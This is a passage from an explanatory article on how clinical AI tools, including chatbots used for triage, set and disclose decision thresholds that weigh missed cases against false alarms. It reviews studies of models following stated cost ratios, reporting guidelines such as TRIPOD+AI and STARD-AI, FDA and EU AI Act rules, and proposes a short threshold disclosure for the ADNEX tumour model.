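Basu also added a sentence about the patient's wishes to each case, such as a preference for quality of life over length of life. When the preference clearly favoured more or less aggressive treatment, the advice moved in that direction 62.5% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The average shift was 0.5 to 1.1 points on the five-point scale, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. (Basu also gives this percentage as 3% to 7%, which doesn't fit the other figures.) Every answer acknowledged the patient's wishes, even when the advice stayed the same.

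That pilot used only two cases and models that are now out of date. It also can't show whether the shifts were too small, because nobody can say how far "quality of life matters more" should move a recommendation. A stated cost ratio implies an exact threshold, so a model's use of it can be checked. Yamin and colleagues told their models how bad a missed emergency was relative to a needless referral, using seven ratios from 100 times as bad to a hundredth as bad, and estimated the ratio each model applied.

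GPT-5.4 followed the instructions closely at every reasoning level, and the DeepSeek models did so with reasoning on. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and the DeepSeek models without reasoning hardly moved. These results are better than the earlier ones for GPT-5, where stating a set of costs moved the implied ratios the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

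A model that only partly follows a patient's instruction may do her little harm. Suppose she asks for a ratio of 100, a threshold of 1%, and the model applies a ratio of 20, a threshold of 4.8%. If her risk is 3%, the model wrongly advises her to stay at home. By the formula for a mismatched cut-off, she loses (0.03 − 0.01)/0.99, or about 2% of the value of finding an emergency. The models that ignored the instruction are a bigger concern, because a user can't easily tell when this has happened.

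Stating a threshold instead of a ratio gave similar results in the triage cases. It worked much less well in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a non-medical test of open models that were supposed to answer a question only if they were likely enough to be right. When the stated threshold rose by 40 percentage points, the threshold the models applied rose by only 7 to 31 points in two model families and fell in another. A clinic that runs an open model on its own computers should therefore check that the model follows a stated threshold before relying on it.

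### Whether the stated probabilities are good enough

Software could avoid this problem by asking the model only for a probability and applying the threshold itself. Applying a patient's own threshold this way requires calibrated probabilities, but Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models were poorly calibrated even though they ranked patients well. Verbal confidence ratings are no substitute, since 96% of the chatbots' ratings in the psychiatric test were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies.

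Poor calibration also makes an implied threshold harder to interpret. Suppose a model sends patients to hospital whenever it estimates their risk of an emergency at above 20%, which looks like a cost ratio of 4. If half of the patients it puts at 20% really have an emergency, the true risk at its threshold is 50%, which gives a ratio of 1. This could explain why two results for GPT-5-mini seem to conflict. Judged against its own probabilities, its decisions put more weight on missed emergencies. Judged against doctors' assessments in a larger set of cases, it found only 42% of emergencies, as if it put more weight on avoiding hospital visits.

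Written cases can't show how well calibrated a chatbot would be in use. In that larger set, 51% of the cases counted as emergencies, including many where doctors were unsure whether the patient needed the emergency department. The share is presumably far lower among people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms. A model with accurate probabilities for those people could therefore seem to underestimate the risk in the test. Measuring its calibration in use would require comparing its estimates with what happened to real patients.

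A hospital that uses a fixed cut-off only needs the model to rank cases well. Yamin and colleagues suggest that its clinicians review a sample of local cases, state their cost ratio and find the model score that best fits it. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) supports this approach for models that read medical images. The software compares the probability that the model assigns to a fixed answer with an adjustable cut-off. The best cut-off was below 50% for 11 of 13 classes of finding, so the models answered "no" too often by default. The best cut-off also varied between datasets, which is a reason to set it locally.

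Someone using a chatbot at home has no set of reviewed cases, so the developer has to choose the threshold for her. Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system ask for the user's priorities before it gives advice, or apply a clearly stated default that puts safety first. A frightened user is unlikely to give a reliable cost ratio, so the default will apply in most cases. A developer that had tested its chatbot on real patients could state the default plainly, for instance by saying that the chatbot advises going to hospital when the chance of an emergency is above about 5%.

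## What reporting standards and regulators require

Reporting guidelines require researchers to explain how they chose a model's cut-off, and regulators assess how well a tool works before a company can sell it. But neither the main guidelines nor the main US and EU rules require a developer to state whose weighing of false positives against false negatives the cut-off reflects.

### Four items in TRIPOD+AI

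TRIPOD+AI is the main guideline for papers that develop or test clinical prediction models. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, published it to replace a 2015 checklist that dealt mainly with traditional statistical models. It has 27 main items, and four of its requirements bear directly on cost trade-offs:

| Item | What researchers must report | What they can omit and still comply |
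|---|---|---|
| 12e | Every measure and plot they used to judge the model, and why | Any measure of clinical value |
| 13 | Why and how they corrected for class imbalance, if they did, and any recalibration afterwards | The recalibration itself |
| 15 | Whether the model gives probabilities or classes, the reason for any classes, and how they identified the thresholds | The cost ratio, and whose it is |
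| 19 | Any involvement of patients and the public, or that there was none | The involvement itself |

Item 12e of TRIPOD+AI mentions clinical utility only as an example, alongside discrimination (how well a model ranks patients) and calibration. A team can therefore comply by reporting only the AUC, as long as it explains why. Van Calster and colleagues, several of whom also worked on TRIPOD+AI, are stricter and consider a measure such as net benefit essential.

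Readers can learn from item 13 that balancing the classes may have inflated a model's predicted risks, which the AUC would not show. They can then allow for the inflation or ask for a recalibrated model.

Item 15 comes closest to requiring a cost judgement, but it applies only to studies that develop a model. A hospital often chooses its cut-off later, when it tests an existing model on its own patients. If the hospital publishes the results, item 15 doesn't require it to explain that choice.

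Item 19, on patient involvement, nearly failed to make the list. Collins and colleagues surveyed experts in two rounds, and an item needed at least 70% of respondents to call it desirable or essential. Patient involvement received 69% in the second round, which had 200 respondents. The steering group kept it for discussion at the final meeting, which voted to include it. Only three of the 200 respondents gave patient representation or engagement as one of their fields, so the 69% mostly reflects the views of researchers and clinicians. Nine members of a patient and public group also discussed the draft at a meeting that was not in the original plan, and two of them attended the final meeting.

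Even a full answer to item 19 may contain nothing about the threshold. For example, patients might have helped to word an information leaflet without being told that there was a threshold to choose.

TRIPOD+AI sets out what a paper should report. It does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model, and Collins and colleagues add that it is not a tool for judging quality. A team could therefore report that it used a 50% cut-off because that was the software's default, and still satisfy item 15. The guideline is also aimed mainly at models that do not generate text. *TRIPOD + AI statement*, a page in the EQUATOR Network's directory of reporting guidelines, lists a separate 2025 guideline, TRIPOD-LLM, for studies of large language models.

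### Thresholds in other guidelines

STARD-AI covers studies that compare an AI's diagnoses with the best available evidence of who has the disease. More than 240 people helped develop it, and it has 18 new or modified items (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). Researchers must define the cut-off, give a rationale for it and distinguish cut-offs they specified in advance from exploratory ones. This requirement has the same wording as in the 2015 version for all diagnostic tests (EQUATOR Network, 2015, *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*).

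That last distinction guards against inflated results, because if a team tries every cut-off on its test patients and reports the best one, the tool will probably do worse on the next group. But a cut-off chosen in advance can still imply a cost ratio that no patient would accept. STARD-AI improves on TRIPOD+AI in one respect, because a hospital that publishes an accuracy study of an existing tool also has to explain its cut-off, but it has no item on patient involvement.

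PROBAST+AI, a set of 34 questions for judging the quality of a prediction model and the evidence for it, is stricter about class imbalance. If developers balanced their data, the assessor asks whether they recalibrated the model afterwards, and a "no" counts against them. Another question is whether the researchers evaluated performance appropriately, with net benefit as one example, but none of the questions mentions a threshold.

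DECIDE-AI, which covers the first small studies of a tool in live use, has no item on thresholds either. It does require researchers to describe what the tool shows its users, how staff reached the final decision and how often they departed from the tool's advice, so readers can learn whether doctors saw a probability or only a flag. Researchers must also report any change to the tool during the study, with the reason and any effect on outcomes. That should cover a change to the cut-off halfway through, as happened when Google's mammography AI ran in the background in London.

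The 2023 JMIR AI editorial *Reporting and Methodological Observations on Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Studies* tells researchers to document the classification threshold and justify its value, because it affects the relative cost of wrong decisions. It adds that the common default of 0.5 is not always a good choice.

### How often studies explain their thresholds

Audits suggest that many papers don't meet even the existing requirements. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* (2025) checked 28 studies of cancer patients against TRIPOD+AI. Half met the item on model output, which includes thresholds, and a quarter met the item on class imbalance. *Systematic review of artificial intelligence and radiomics for preoperative prediction* (2025) applied the older TRIPOD checklist to 11 studies of throat cancer and found that 36% reported how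 they identified risk groups.

Patient involvement is reported even less often. *Machine learning and deep learning for predicting acute exacerbation* (2026) found it reported in one of 13 studies of chronic lung disease, and *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer* (2025) found it reported in none of the studies it examined. One sentence saying that no patients were involved would have satisfied item 19, so the effort required can't explain why researchers left it out.

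These percentages need careful interpretation. Many of the audited papers presumably came out before TRIPOD+AI, so their authors could not have followed it. An auditor may also mark a paper down for not reporting how class imbalance was handled when its authors did nothing to handle it. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (2026) points out that TRIPOD+AI also contains items with no counterpart in the older checklist, so machine learning studies judged by the new list can look worse than conventional studies judged by the old one.

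Compliance scores also don't show whether the explanations are good. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* (2026) is more informative because it lists how each study of delirium, a sudden state of confusion, set its threshold. Of the first 18 studies in its alphabetical table, three have no threshold recorded. Four maximised the Youden index, three flagged a fixed share of patients (such as the 15% at highest risk), one fixed the sensitivity at 80%, and one maximised statistical scores. For the other six, the table gives a cut-off or notes that there was one, but gives no reason for it. None of the 18 entries mentions how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

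Where the table gives a cut-off as a number, the threshold formula shows what it implies:

| Cut-off | How the study set it | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | Youden index | 10.8 |
| 12% and 15% | Youden index | 7.3 and 5.7 |
| 14.1% | No reason listed | 6.1 |
| 20% | Given as an example | 4 |
| 40% | Lowered from 50% | 1.5 |
| 50% | Fixed | 1 |

In the first study, finding one more patient with delirium is worth almost 11 false alarms, and in the last it is worth only one. The ratios hold only if the scores are calibrated probabilities, and the hospitals may have planned different responses to an alarm. Still, doctors' or patients' views of delirium are unlikely to differ this much between studies. The cut-offs more likely differ because the researchers used different statistical methods.

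### What the FDA reviews

In the United States, diagnostic AI generally counts as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise it before a company can sell it. The FDA does not prescribe a cost ratio. Most AI devices reach the market by the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The sensitivity and specificity that a company submits describe its product at a particular operating point. If the FDA compares these figures with the older product's, the older product's trade-off can become the standard for the new one.

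The FDA weighs benefits against risks directly for new kinds of device and for high-risk devices. Its guidance lists harm from false positives and false negatives among the risks. Companies may, but need not, submit studies of which risks patients would accept in return for which benefits.

Under the FDA's 510(k) rules, a company needs a new submission if it changes an authorised device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Changing the cut-off could easily qualify. On Wynants and colleagues' figures, for example, raising the cut-off for ADNEX from 10% to 31% would increase missed cancers from 12 to 49 in every 1,000 women.

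Since the end of 2022, the law has also let the FDA authorise changes in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan". FDA guidance asks the company to describe the planned changes, explain how it will test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. This would suit a fixed clinical threshold with an adjustable score. For example, a plan for a mammography tool could keep the threshold at a 2% risk of cancer and let the company find the matching score for each new scanner. A company could also seek authorisation from the start for a range of thresholds from which hospitals could choose.

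Some decision-support software is exempt from FDA review. To qualify, it must not analyse medical images, and doctors must be able to review the basis of its recommendations independently so that they don't rely mainly on the software. If the software recommends surgery for a patient with an 8% risk, a doctor can hardly review that advice without knowing the risk threshold it uses. A company that hides the threshold therefore seems to have a weaker claim to the exemption.

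### Decision support in US health records

Another US rule, known as HTI-1 and dating from 2024, covers predictive tools in electronic health records. A company that supplies such a tool with its certified record system must let users see 31 "source attributes", including the tool's intended use, the kind of output it gives, who was in the training data and how well it performed in tests. The attributes do not include a cost ratio or the source of a threshold, so a doctor could read all of them for a sepsis alert without learning how many false alarms per case of sepsis someone had thought acceptable.

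In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing even this disclosure requirement, in a rule called HTI-5 that is part of a wider cut in regulation. A hospital that wants the information should require it in its contract with the supplier, and should check the current text of the rule before relying on the rule.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs assessment by an outside body, as most diagnostic software does. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, the metrics used and the circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The instructions must also help users interpret the output. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard or override its recommendations.

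Neither article mentions the relative cost of errors. A provider could state a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 70% and leave the hospital to work out that the threshold means accepting nine false positives for one more true positive. The right to override is also less useful to a doctor who sees only a flag, because she can't tell whether the patient was just above the threshold or far above it.

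The Act comes closer to the issue in Annex IV, which requires the provider's technical documentation to state what the system is designed to optimise for, its main design choices and the reasons for them. An explanation of a class weight or cut-off would fit there. But this documentation is for regulators and assessors, so patients and doctors would not normally see it.

The rules for changes after approval are similar to those in the United States. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, and the instructions must describe any changes that the provider planned and had assessed in advance. A hospital that makes a substantial modification itself can take on the provider's legal duties, so hospitals have a strong reason to make sure the instructions allow for the thresholds they may want to use.

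The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, including emergency patient triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to show that a device's risks are acceptable when weighed against its benefits to patients.

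### A threshold without a valuation

Even a careful paper can leave out the most important judgement. *Update of a prediction model for postoperative shoulder stiffness* (2025) presents a model that predicts stiffness after shoulder tendon surgery. Patients at high risk could have more intensive or earlier rehabilitation, such as physiotherapy or water therapy. Four experienced surgeons set three thresholds, 10%, 15% and 25%, knowing that about 10% of all patients develop stiffness.

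This is better than most of the delirium studies. The paper reports who chose the thresholds and gives the model's sensitivity and specificity at each of them, as Wynants and colleagues recommend. But the stated reason for the thresholds is how common stiffness is, and the paper doesn't compare how bad stiffness is with how bad unneeded physiotherapy is. The three thresholds imply cost ratios of 9, 5.7 and 3. A patient who dreads months with a stiff shoulder might accept 30 unneeded courses of physiotherapy for each one that is needed, which would put her threshold at about 3%.

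A team can answer item 15 by saying that it maximised the Youden index, consulted four surgeons or surveyed 500 patients, because each answer explains how it identified the threshold. Of these, only the survey reports what patients would accept, while maximising the Youden index gives a cut-off that reflects nobody's view of how serious each error is. A phrase like "based on clinical consensus" would also comply, though readers couldn't tell whether the people who agreed were surgeons, patients or managers.

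Journals could close this gap by extending item 15. After "how the thresholds were identified", they could add "the cost ratio each one implies, and whose judgement that ratio represents". The item should also apply to studies that evaluate an existing model at a particular threshold.

### A five-line disclosure for ADNEX

Doctors and patients need the same information in a shorter form. A hospital that uses ADNEX to choose between two kinds of surgery could publish the following. Van Calster and colleagues discuss the thresholds, and the error counts come from Wynants and colleagues' figures. The hospital's arrangements are invented.

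| Line | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Decision | ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. We use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery for women who are already due to have an operation. |
| Threshold | We recommend advanced surgery at a risk of 10% or more. This means accepting up to nine unneeded advanced operations to find one more cancer. |
| Whose judgement | Specialists recommended 10% in an international consensus statement. Clinicians from several countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. We have not yet asked our own patients. |
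| Other thresholds | In every 1,000 women, a 10% threshold misses about 12 cancers and flags 177 women without cancer. At 6% the figures are 8 and 230, and at 31% they are 49 and 89. |
| Changes | You can see your own risk and ask us to use a different threshold. The head of gynaecological oncology approves any change to the default, and we check it against our own results every year. |

A developer or hospital should already have most of this information. The first two lines follow from the answer to item 15 and some arithmetic, and the fourth needs only the results of an ordinary validation study. The third line closes the gap. It also gives a hospital a reason to ask its own patients, because a hospital that hasn't must publicly write "we have not yet asked our own patients."

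The fourth line lets a reader check the threshold against her own values. Lowering the threshold from 10% to 6% would find about four more cancers and flag about 53 more women without cancer, or about 13 for each extra cancer found. A woman who thinks that worthwhile could reasonably ask for the lower threshold. A hospital with a different mix of patients should replace the error counts with its own.

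The disclosure covers one decision, so a hospital that also used ADNEX for referrals to a cancer centre would need a second version. It is narrower than a Values In the Model label but more useful to someone making the decision it covers.

### Whether developers would answer by rote

Researchers already have long forms to fill in, and another question might produce only stock phrases. Collins and colleagues themselves want patient involvement to go beyond "a mere tick box exercise". *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) breaks the guideline into 136 elements for scoring papers, some with automated rules. Such scores make papers easier to compare, but they measure whether information is present, so a poor reason for a threshold can score as well as a good one.

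An editor who checks only that a reporting checklist's cut-off entry is filled in may learn nothing about the cut-off. For example, in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* that accompanies a study based on sound recordings, the entries for the cut-off's rationale and for missing data both just refer to the third paragraph of a methods section. Several other entries are blank, including those for the sample size and for any assessment of fairness.

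Requiring authors to follow a reporting standard can still improve reporting. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* compares 39 diagnostic studies published in the journal Radiology in 2015 with 27 published in 2019, when the journal required authors to use STARD. The share that stated their objectives and hypotheses rose from 31% to 59%. The share that reported whether they had included patients consecutively, at random or for convenience rose from 56% to 93%. Reporting of other items barely improved, such as where and when the researchers found their patients (56% to 63%). The samples are small, and other things may have changed at the journal between those years.

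The best protection against rote answers is to require numbers that readers can check. For example, they can confirm that a 10% threshold implies a ratio of nine. A team that maximised the Youden index in bowel screening would have to publish its ratio of 499, and would probably notice that this ratio needs defending. Some teams would still copy a ratio from an earlier paper, but readers could trace it to its source.

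Whose judgement the ratio represents is harder to check, but even a careless answer can be useful. If a developer writes "software default", a hospital knows that nobody has weighed the two errors and that it should weigh them itself before switching the tool on.
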